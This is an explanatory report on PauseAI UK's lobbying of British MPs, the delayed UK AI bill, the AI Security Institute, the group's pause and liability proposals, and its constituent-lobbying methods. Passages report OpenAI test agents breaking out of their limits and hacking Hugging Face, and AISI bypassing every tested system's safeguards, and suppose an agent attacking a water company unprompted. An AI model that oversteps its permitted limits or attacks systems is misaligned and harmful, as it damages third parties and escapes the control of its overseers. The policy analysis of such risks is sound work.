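# PauseAI UK's lobbying of MPs and its positions on British AI legislation

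## PauseAI UK and Britain's promised AI bill

PauseAI UK is a small British campaign group. Its main demand is an international pause, in which states would agree to stop developing more powerful frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) until people can build and govern it safely. It wants Britain to lead the way to this agreement. The group organises marches and conferences, and it also lobbies Parliament. In 2024 the Labour Party promised an AI bill that would bind the developers of the most powerful models. The bill is an obvious target for the group's lobbying, but as of December 2026 it still has no text.

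Joseph Miller directs PauseAI UK, and Matilda da Rui is his deputy. The group belongs to a federation of national chapters, including the French and German ones, that are separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI Global provides new chapters' first funds and coordinates work across countries. PauseAI US is not part of the federation and cooperates with it only informally. Until recently, PauseAI UK was a division of PauseAI Global and did not seek its own donations. In early 2025 Miller ran it mostly alone, and its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 it co-organised a march of about 300 people, by the organisers' rough count, past the offices of AI companies in London. The other organiser was Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does.

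PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of that, but could promise to continue only until the end of June 2026. In the first half of that year, PauseAI UK had no funding secured for the months after June and was looking for donors. A group with that budget cannot match the public affairs team of a large company, so it has to know which parliamentary procedures give outsiders some influence.

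### How an outside group can change British law

Most major British laws start as government bills. Civil servants draft the text, a minister introduces it, and the elected House of Commons and the appointed House of Lords each take it through the same stages. At second reading members debate the principle. At committee stage they examine the bill clause by clause, usually in the Commons through a Public Bill Committee of MPs whose party balance matches that of the whole House. At report stage the rest of the House can revise the text, and third reading is the final vote. When both Houses agree on the wording, the King gives his assent. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable, and Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so ministers can nearly always pass the clauses they want and defeat the amendments they dislike.

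A campaign group has no formal role in amending a bill, but it can write an amendment and find a member willing to table it. The amendment must fall within the scope of the bill, and in the Commons the chair decides which amendments members will debate. Most amendments fail, often because the member withdraws them after hearing the minister's reply. The realistic goal is a concession, which a failed amendment can still win if the minister refuses its wording but later proposes a government amendment with some of the same substance. The odds are somewhat better in the Lords, where no party has a majority and peers can debate every amendment tabled. Governments sometimes lose votes there, though the Commons can reverse the result when the bill returns.

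A private member's bill, which comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister, gets far less time than a government bill. The Commons normally sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for such bills, and the winners of a ballot go first. If a bill comes up at the end of the day without a debate, one MP can stop it by calling out "object". Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried this route with AI. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, he describes his AI (Regulation) Bill of 2023 as creating an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and find the gaps between them. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when that Parliament ended for the general election.

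Other procedures don't change the law but put ministers on the record. MPs hold Westminster Hall debates outside the main chamber, and a minister must attend and respond. Select committees, which are cross-party groups of members, examine issues in more depth. They invite written evidence from anyone, question witnesses and publish recommendations. By convention the government replies within two months, but it can reject all the recommendations.

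A committee can also move faster than a small group expects. On 13 October 2026 the Commons business committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to a panel from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished by hearing from government officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four weeks later it sent its report to the printer. A campaigner who began drafting evidence only when the inquiry opened would have had little time to influence that report.

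### From the manifesto to December 2026

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the legislative programme for the session, the government made a weaker commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no bill. The plan was delayed in 2025, when journalists reported that ministers were reluctant to diverge from the Trump administration. By the summer, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was talking of a broader bill in the next session that would also cover copyright.

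By February 2026, according to Holmes, the government had produced neither draft AI legislation nor a preparatory consultation document, even though ministers had accepted that frontier AI might need targeted law. A new session followed, with a new King's Speech, and Andy Burnham became prime minister, but the AI bill has still not appeared. On 30 November, MPs on the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, asked him about a bill, and he indicated that common international principles should come first. The government has set no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

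Over two and a half years, the promised AI bill has gone from a commitment to an intention, and then to something that depends on other countries. No minister seems to have formally abandoned it. The promise is hard to campaign on because there is no refusal to overturn and no draft to improve.

### The AI Security Institute

Instead of a law, Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In a letter explaining the change of name to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. He also wrote that the danger might come not only from people misusing the models but from the models themselves,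 which is PauseAI UK's main worry.

AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists, who examine models from the leading companies, often before release. This autumn, it found that two OpenAI tools could get through its hardest hacking test in five hours. In a speech covered in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, put AISI's annual funding at £80m, compared with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2tn.

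AISI cannot compel anyone to do anything. The business committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The government's own account supports the committee. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons on 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said officials had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's early access to the most powerful models. The effort succeeded, and AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it would not have been necessary if AISI had a legal right to see models.

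### Pressure from Parliament

Parliamentary pressure for legislation was greater in the autumn of 2026 than in any earlier period, and most of it came from people with no connection to PauseAI UK. It started with a letter to Narayan on 4 September from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that, or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

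Four days later Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Superintelligence usually means AI that would far exceed human abilities, and the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating it in the UK. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher give a short speech proposing a new law. This draws attention to a proposal, but the resulting bill is unlikely to pass because it queues behind those of the ballot winners on Fridays. The second reading of Sobel's bill was set for Friday 13 November.

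More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September asking him to back the private member's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter should not be credited to PauseAI UK, because it was published by ControlAI, a separate and better-staffed campaign group that lobbies the same parliamentarians. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, which makes it very unlikely to become law, however many parliamentarians signed the letter.

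On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its inquiry took more than a year and included ten oral evidence sessions and over 70 written submissions. The committee called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also objected that developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations are often weaker and worse placed to spot a risk.

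It would be easy to count this as a third voice for the same cause, and that would be a mistake. Most of the committee's examples concern harms that people suffer now: sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, face recognition in public places. A law written to meet them could leave the training of frontier AI more or less alone. The voices are not wholly independent either, since Sobel chairs the committee. (Its other members include Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and a crossbench peer, so the report is hardly his personal manifesto.)

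The business committee's report of 18 November comes much nearer to what Labour promised. The committee, led by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a deployment. It also found insufficient controls on training and on what companies do with a model internally before release, which matters to anyone who thinks the danger begins before a product reaches the public. The committee wants an AI Safety Bill and a regulator separate from AISI, but its proposals stop well short of a pause. Its stated aim is to spread AI through the economy, and it argues for regulation because people will not adopt what they do not trust.

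Ministers have replied to the human rights committee but not yet to the business committee. The first reply was due on 14 November and was published on 20 November, after a coalition of rights organisations had complained to Burnham about the lack of a response. According to Business Quarter, it emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, roughly the arrangement the committee had described as patchy and confused. By convention, ministers reply within two months, so their reply to the business committee is due by mid-January 2027.

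### Why the government will not legislate yet

On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), his remedy is for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. He aims to have the compact agreed at the G20 summit in November 2027, but conceded to MPs that some safeguards might have to start sooner. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

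The fullest case against a British law came from the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, in a BBC interview on 6 December. He rejected both a law to slow frontier AI and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He added that the AI race is largely between the United States and China, and that having rules with no one to regulate is as bad as having players with no rules. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

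The jurisdiction argument is strong against a purely British attempt to slow AI down, and the business committee accepts that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. The argument is weaker against a testing duty, which would apply to what a company sells in Britain and would not have to cover its work in a Californian laboratory. Byrne's answer to Reynolds is that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell in Britain. The claim that there is no one to regulate is also not quite true, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

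The remaining fear, of losing access, depends on a prediction about how companies would behave, which nobody has tested in Britain. Reynolds is right that the law would do real harm if companies would rather delay or withhold a model than submit it to a British regulator, since Britain would lose some of the tools it needs for cyber defence, but he is wrong if they consider the British market worth the trouble of a test. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI might ease this fear, because the institute's scientists could go on working with companies without also policing them, but it would not reassure officials who think any regulator would damage the relationship.

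The government's position is also less settled than Reynolds made it sound. In September Narayan (2026) assured Byrne in writing that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 19 October ministers tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the problems AI raises, but ministers have chosen to attach new AI powers to it, and in October it was already in the Lords.

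## What PauseAI UK asks the government to do

PauseAI UK wants the international pause, a liability bill, and a legal guarantee that AISI will receive information it now gets only through voluntary disclosure or public reports. The group exists to seek the pause, but it calls the liability bill the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

PauseAI UK gives two reasons for pursuing smaller demands: they directly make AI safer, and they can win the group influence and credibility with politicians. It cites a 2025 open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and believes the letter helped establish the group's voice in British AI policy. The group may gradually stop pressing for its larger demand as it campaigns for modest laws. It acknowledges that it has strong short-term incentives to water down its message, and relies partly on its name to prevent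 this.

### The international pause

PauseAI UK has adopted PauseAI Global's pause proposal as its main policy goal. In the April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) proposes an international AI Safety Agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. In an earlier version (PauseAI, 2025), the agency would be responsible for approving both large training runs and the release of finished models.

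That version covers any general AI model that meets one of three tests: more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This is about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which PauseAI (2024) had named as the limit. With a limit that low, companies could not train a new model even as good as the ones they already sell unless they could guarantee its safety. The pause might also be very long. The 2025 text says that nobody may ever work out how to keep such systems under control, and that in that case nobody should ever train them.

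If developers learned to build a safe superhuman system, a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could still veto its deployment. They could also object to details, such as the instructions it receives or the values its makers give it. PauseAI UK has in mind countries that expect to miss out on the benefits and hold out for a fair share, and democracies that block a system they believe an authoritarian state would use against its own people. The veto matters because the agency would control any superhuman AI before deployment and could use it to enforce the agreement. Without a check on the agency, the proposal would create the kind of concentrated power that PauseAI warns about. The strength of that check depends on how many countries make a coalition "sufficiently large", which the phrase leaves open.

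Enforcement relies on only a few companies being able to make advanced AI chips. PauseAI UK generally leaves such details to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. According to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. States that controlled these companies could track new chips and deny them to anyone outside the agreement.

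*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, would have members gather their chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. No unmonitored site could hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit in PauseAI's 2025 proposal.

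PauseAI UK asks Britain itself to act through diplomacy. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government chairs an international network of AI security institutes. PauseAI's petition *The UK Must Lead on AI Safety at Global Summits* asks the government to use this kind of standing. PauseAI UK hopes the prime minister will commit to opening negotiations on a pause. Britain's G20 presidency is an obvious opportunity, but Andy Burnham plans to devote it to his Manchester Compact, which would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

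### Kendall's objection, and a power that refuses to join

The government attacked the idea most directly on 28 April 2026, when technology secretary Liz Kendall spoke at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, said that to "Pause AI" would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that it would signal that the country was closed to new ideas and leave other nations to exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage.

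PauseAI UK replied that Kendall had misdescribed its demand. "No serious advocate is calling for Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally," Miller said in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*. The group wants an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, so specialised tools such as those for medical diagnosis could continue. Kendall had also told her audience that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the group agreed with her about the concentration of power.

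The reply correctly describes what PauseAI UK is asking for, but PauseAI wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now". It mainly meant the United States, and it added that no country could be expected to hold back for long while others carried on. A minister could still cite the statement as evidence that campaigners want a unilateral halt. The exemption for specialised tools also would not protect all the British talent Kendall was defending, because a pause would apply to Google DeepMind's most advanced work in London.

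Her objection becomes much stronger if the United States or China refuses to sign. PauseAI calls the involvement of both countries crucial, but also wants a treaty process that no single country can veto. These conditions conflict because any country the treaty cannot work without can veto it in practice, whatever the negotiating rules are.

MIRI's researchers accept that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going. They also accept that a partial agreement could slow the most cautious developers while reckless ones raced ahead, which is close to Kendall's point. To encourage countries to join, they propose that members offer supervised computing power to those that do, and deny chips to those that don't and ban imports of their AI services. Against a state that seemed to be pursuing superintelligence, the MIRI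 Technical Governance Team proposes sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally disabling or seizing hardware.

This might work against a small or middle-sized country, but the plan assumes that the United States and China are both members. If the United States stayed out, the members would be trying to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them. If China stayed out, it would keep the chips it already had and continue developing its own, and better algorithms could reduce the number it needed. Sabotaging data centres in either country would mean attacking a nuclear power.

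PauseAI UK could answer the objection more fully by asking for a treaty that binds nobody until both the United States and China have ratified it. Britain would give up nothing until then. But the treaty might never take effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which 44 named states must ratify before it takes effect, is still not in force.

The government's more recent arguments are easier for the group to answer. Jonathan Reynolds says that no single country could pass a law to slow frontier AI. That is a reason to seek an agreement between countries, and it doesn't imply that one is impossible.

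### The liability bill

In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK launched a campaign for a liability bill, which Britain could pass without other countries' consent. The campaign includes a policy briefing for MPs and an open letter asking the prime minister to support legislation. In its public summary for volunteers visiting Parliament in June, PauseAI UK asks for a law that makes AI companies legally responsible when their models "enable critical harms", such as cyber-attacks on national infrastructure and threats to biosecurity. The group argues that those who profit from creating a catastrophic risk should bear responsibility if the catastrophe happens, and that this would give them a reason to prevent it.

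The summary leaves most of the legal questions open. It refers to both "AI companies" and "AI developers", so it is unclear whether a business that builds a product on someone else's model would also be liable. It sets no threshold for a critical harm. Most importantly, it does not specify a standard of liability. Under strict liability, a developer would pay damages even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, whereas under a fault standard the victim would have to show that the developer was careless. Parliament could also choose a middle option and presume carelessness unless the developer proved otherwise.

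The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning organisation, has published a fuller proposal in an American model bill. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them, and none could argue in its defence that the AI had acted on its own. PauseAI UK has not necessarily adopted any of these rules.

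The standard can make a large difference to whether a victim can recover its losses from an AI developer. Suppose a criminal takes out an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model, gets around its safeguards and uses it to break into a water company's control system. The attack wrecks the pumps, cuts off water to 200,000 homes for four days and costs the company £40m. The police never find the criminal, and the company has no contract with the developer.

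The answer under present English law is probably no. The best guide is a July 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement does not bind the courts, but few cases on AI harms have reached them. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that software on its own is unlikely to count as a product under the Act. The water company would therefore have to sue for negligence and show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused foreseeable damage.

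The criminal's own choice is the main obstacle to holding the developer liable. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows some buyers will misuse knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation between the manufacturer and the injury. Exceptions apply if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. But the more general-purpose the model, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for an exception to apply.

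The water company's chances therefore depend on details it may struggle to discover. Its claim would be much stronger if the developer's staff had seen the attack in progress and left the account open, but would probably fail if they had noticed nothing despite reasonable monitoring. Even if the claim succeeded, the company would receive less if its own security had been poor. A factory that closed for four days because it had no water would usually recover nothing for its lost profits, because English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss.

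Under the proposal, the developer would be responsible if its model had "enabled" the attack and the attack counted as a critical harm. If liability were strict, the water company would have to prove only the model's role and its own losses. Under a fault standard, it would again have to argue about safeguards, though a statute could at least make clear that the developer can be liable even when a criminal is involved. The claim could also fail because the harm was below the threshold for critical harm. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at around 50 deaths or $1bn of damage, and an attack costing £40m would fall far below that.

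The word "enable" would also raise a problem of causation. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the developer could say that the criminal would have succeeded with a rival model or with no AI at all. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce thinks courts could sometimes ask instead whether the conduct materially contributed to the damage, but this applies where several parties have each breached a duty of care. To make developers liable when they had broken no existing duty, a bill would have to create a new duty or impose liability without one.

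Existing law is more helpful to the victim when nobody intends an attack, for example if a business gives an AI agent a routine task and the agent breaks into the water company's system on its own initiative. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer or the business deploying the agent would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the Taskforce's statement came out, which will make it harder for developers to call such behaviour unforeseeable. The liability bill would therefore change the law most where people misuse AI, although PauseAI UK's greatest worry is AI that acts outside human control.

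Opponents of the bill can cite the Taskforce's general conclusion that English law can handle AI harms without a new liability regime. But Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind the statement, describes it as an account of existing law, not a proposal for reform. The law can handle a case clearly and still leave the victim to bear the loss, as it probably would in the water company's case. Whether that is the right result is for Parliament to decide. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is already reviewing whether product liability should extend to software.

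The argument for changing the result is that the developer can improve safeguards, watch for misuse and buy insurance, while the water company has no influence over the model. But a developer cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Foreign companies might also withhold their models from Britain, as Reynolds fears they would if Parliament required testing. And the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the harm would exceed everything the company owns, as it would in the worst disasters PauseAI UK has in mind. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents but could not cover human extinction.

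MPs may also ask volunteers whether the bill is an indirect way to pause AI development. In 2024 PauseAI listed liability for crimes committed with AI among the measures that "effectively slow down" AI development. The argument for compensating the water company does not depend on wanting to slow AI down.

### AISI and the AI bill

PauseAI UK uses AISI's research as evidence that AI is dangerous. In its reply to Kendall, it cited AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. In January, in written evidence to the Public Bill Committee on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, PauseAI UK (2026) quoted AISI as reporting that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also cited AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.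 By April, Kendall was saying that AI capabilities in general were doubling every four months.

Figures from the government's own institute are a sensible choice of evidence for a small group, because ministers cannot easily dismiss them. But a minister can accept the figures and still reject a pause, as Kendall did. Kendall took the Mythos tests as a reason to be proud of AISI and to share its methods with allies.

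PauseAI UK argues that AISI depends too much on goodwill. In its evidence, it cited Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind released without first giving AISI access. Google did provide early access to the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so the voluntary system had not collapsed, but the earlier release shows that a company can leave AISI out when it chooses.

PauseAI UK's January amendment addresses a different gap. The bill allowed regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre to exchange information about attacks on essential services, but did not let them share it with AISI. PauseAI UK asked that the law require the national team that receives incident reports to send AISI any report of an incident in which AI played a material part. AISI would learn more about failures after they happened, but would not gain a right to test models before release. The business committee's November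 2026 report goes further than the amendment on pre-release testing.

PauseAI UK's suggestions for the AI bill are modest. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* (Miller and Matilda da Rui, January 2026) briefed British politicians on the laws of the European Union, California and New York, which all require developers of advanced models to have safety protocols and report serious incidents. The briefing's basic option for Britain is to align with those laws, and it then suggests improvements. It also notes that the laws leave liability for harm mostly unchanged, which helps to explain why PauseAI UK is campaigning for a separate liability bill.

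PauseAI UK is not known to have commented on the business committee's report or Alex Sobel's bill. The committee's call for mandatory incident reporting matches the group's suggestions. It is less clear whether Sobel's bill fits the group's position, because the bill would ban superintelligence in Britain whatever other countries did, while Miller has told ministers he wants an international agreement.

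## How PauseAI UK gets constituents to write to and meet MPs

PauseAI UK's lobbying depends on the House of Commons custom that MPs reply to their own constituents and generally leave everyone else to their own MP. A handful of organisers can approach few MPs, so the group relies on volunteers around the country, who can each approach their own. It gives them a request to put to their MP, a briefing and a draft email, and helps them get a meeting.

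### From the request to the follow-up

The organisers start by choosing a request that an MP can grant. A backbencher cannot open treaty negotiations, but can sign a letter, question a minister or speak in a debate. In June 2026 PauseAI UK asked MPs to sign its open letter on the liability bill. Campaigners can easily leave the request too late in the conversation. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one parliamentarian interrupted her account of the dangers to ask, "what can I do about it?" She now tries to raise the request earlier. Ministers cannot publicly press the government to change its policy, so a volunteer whose MP is a minister should ask them to pass the letter to the responsible department instead.

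MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. García Martínez estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, so they will struggle to follow a briefing or draft email full of technical terms. The global PauseAI organisation offers volunteers everywhere an *Email Builder*, in which they pick one concern and one action. Its standard text cites an American opinion poll and asks the recipient to work towards treaty negotiations. Users have to fill in names and countries by hand, and PauseAI warns them that the template may be out of date. A British volunteer would do better with British evidence, such as the YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

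PauseAI UK's own email builder finds a volunteer's MP, suggests a text and sends the email. The group tells volunteers that they can request a meeting this way in 60 seconds. An email sent that quickly will be much the same as everyone else's, so a few personal sentences are worth adding, as is a full postal address. Open Rights Group's *Block US Big Tech influence from the Data Bill*, another write-to-your-MP campaign, collects addresses because MPs respond only to people they know to be constituents.

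Emails alone win few signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000. lgonza, co-author of an assessment of ControlAI's record up to May 2026, estimates that these directly won about five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Emails may also help indirectly, since García Martínez found that those from constituents made the issue more prominent once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed. But a volunteer's email is most useful for requesting a meeting, preferably on a particular day.

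In the meeting, the volunteer can find out what the MP thinks. García Martínez advises looking up the MP's past contributions in Hansard, the official record of debates, and questioning vague objections. One parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, and she could only challenge that assumption once she had heard it. Volunteers who talk too much don't hear such assumptions, and they may stick to their own worry when the MP has a different one.

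If the MP has not replied, the volunteer can still go to Parliament and fill in a green card to ask to see them. Staff take the card to the chamber, but the MP may be in a committee or away from Westminster, and doesn't have to come out. Visitors also need to allow time for security.

The volunteer then has to follow up, whether the MP was friendly or never answered. García Martínez writes to offices repeatedly, and says that nobody has been angry and some have thanked her. Mistaking politeness for support is a greater risk than annoying an office, because parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that an idea is bad. She looks for actions that show support, such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event in Parliament.

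### The letter to Google DeepMind

In the summer of 2025, volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) appeared on 29 August with 63 signatures. It concerned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google had promised to test models before deploying them, be open about the process, and disclose how outsiders such as governments took part. The signatories argued that Google broke these promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report.

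According to TIME, Google published a model card, where it usually describes safety tests, 22 days after the release. The card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google issued a 17-page update with results from specific evaluations. Google mentioned outside testers in the update but did not name them or reveal whether AISI was one.

The complaint about government testing is stronger than the complaint about lateness, because Google had clearly promised to explain what part governments played and did not answer when journalists asked. It had also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but had not expressly set release day as the deadline. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish its safety results when it launched the finished product. That would be reasonable for a small trial, but Google had already given the model to all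 of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

The signatories made three requests:

1. Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent groups that tested the model, and give the exact dates.

Google accepted none of these in its public response. A spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by AISI, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". But Google told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release. This admission is probably the clearest result of the letter, though TIME's reporter deserves part of the credit. Google had ignored an earlier press question on the subject but answered it for TIME's story about the letter.

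Other companies also fell short. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*, noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. Miller told TIME that his group chose Google DeepMind because it was nearby, in London.

The 63 signatories were 14 MPs, 20 peers, two bishops, ten members of the Scottish Parliament, ten of the Northern Ireland Assembly and seven of the Welsh Senedd. The 27 from the devolved legislatures could not vote on an AI bill at Westminster. The 14 MPs made up about 2% of the Commons and included all four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024. The other six were three Labour MPs, two Conservatives and an independent. The letter therefore had wide cross-party support but very little from the Labour MPs whose votes ministers depend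 on. It also shows a limit of lobbying by constituents. Peers and bishops have no constituents, so at least 22 of the signatures must have come some other way.

PauseAI UK cites AISI's early access to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as an effect of the letter. The timing suggests a connection, but early access was not one of the letter's three requests, and Google may have returned to its usual practice. Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Their December post announced a wider research agreement with AISI, and the talks leading to it could have encouraged early access even without the letter to Hassabis. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had also begun to apply in August 2025. Crediting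 the letter would require evidence of why Google made its decision, such as an account from an official at the company or at AISI.

Google went some way towards meeting the third request. TechRound reported that Google named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, alongside AISI, as independent assessors when it launched Gemini 3. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers only to "specialist independent groups" in its summary of outside testing and gives no dates. It adds that the groups tested a similar earlier version of the model, not the final one.

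### The lobby day of 23 June 2026

For the liability bill, PauseAI UK asked volunteers to come to Westminster on one Tuesday. It asked them to email their MPs beforehand, then hold meetings or fill in green cards between 1pm and 4pm. The group told volunteers which entrance to use and how conversations with MPs usually go, and invited them to the pub afterwards.

Three volunteers from Oxford met their Labour MP, the former minister Anneliese Dodds. One of them had never written to an MP before and had found the idea daunting. She expected the meeting to last ten minutes, but it lasted 45. Dodds seemed sympathetic to the need for guardrails on AI, though her concerns often differed from the volunteer's. Dodds had not yet read the open letter and did not agree to sign it at the meeting, but she said she wanted to follow up and later signed it.

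The volunteers persuaded an MP who already wanted AI regulation to back a particular law. TheyWorkForYou (2026) records that in February 2026 Dodds had signed a letter calling for "strong AI regulation" after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images. By mid-May, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also listed her as a supporter. The result is still useful, because an MP can favour regulation for years without committing to any measure, but it is weak evidence of how the same meeting would go with an MP who was indifferent or hostile.

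PauseAI UK does not appear to have published how many MPs its volunteers met that day, or how many signed as a result. On 26 May, four weeks beforehand, its event page showed 12 people registered. More may have joined later, but 12 people from 12 constituencies could have reached less than 2% of MPs. Without a count of meetings and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether Oxford was typical.

### A hundred volunteers and 650 constituencies

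In the first half of 2026, Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably take part in events or activities when asked. Even if each of the 100 lived in a different constituency, 550 MPs would have no reliable PauseAI UK volunteer among their constituents. The actual number must be higher, because members are concentrated in London.

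PauseAI UK wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers. It imagines 20 in each constituency emailing their MP and turning up to the same meeting, although 10,000 would provide only about 15 per constituency. The group expects most recruits to join as AI systems become more powerful and alarm more people. It plans to organise them through local groups and an online platform, Catalyse, that matches volunteers with projects.

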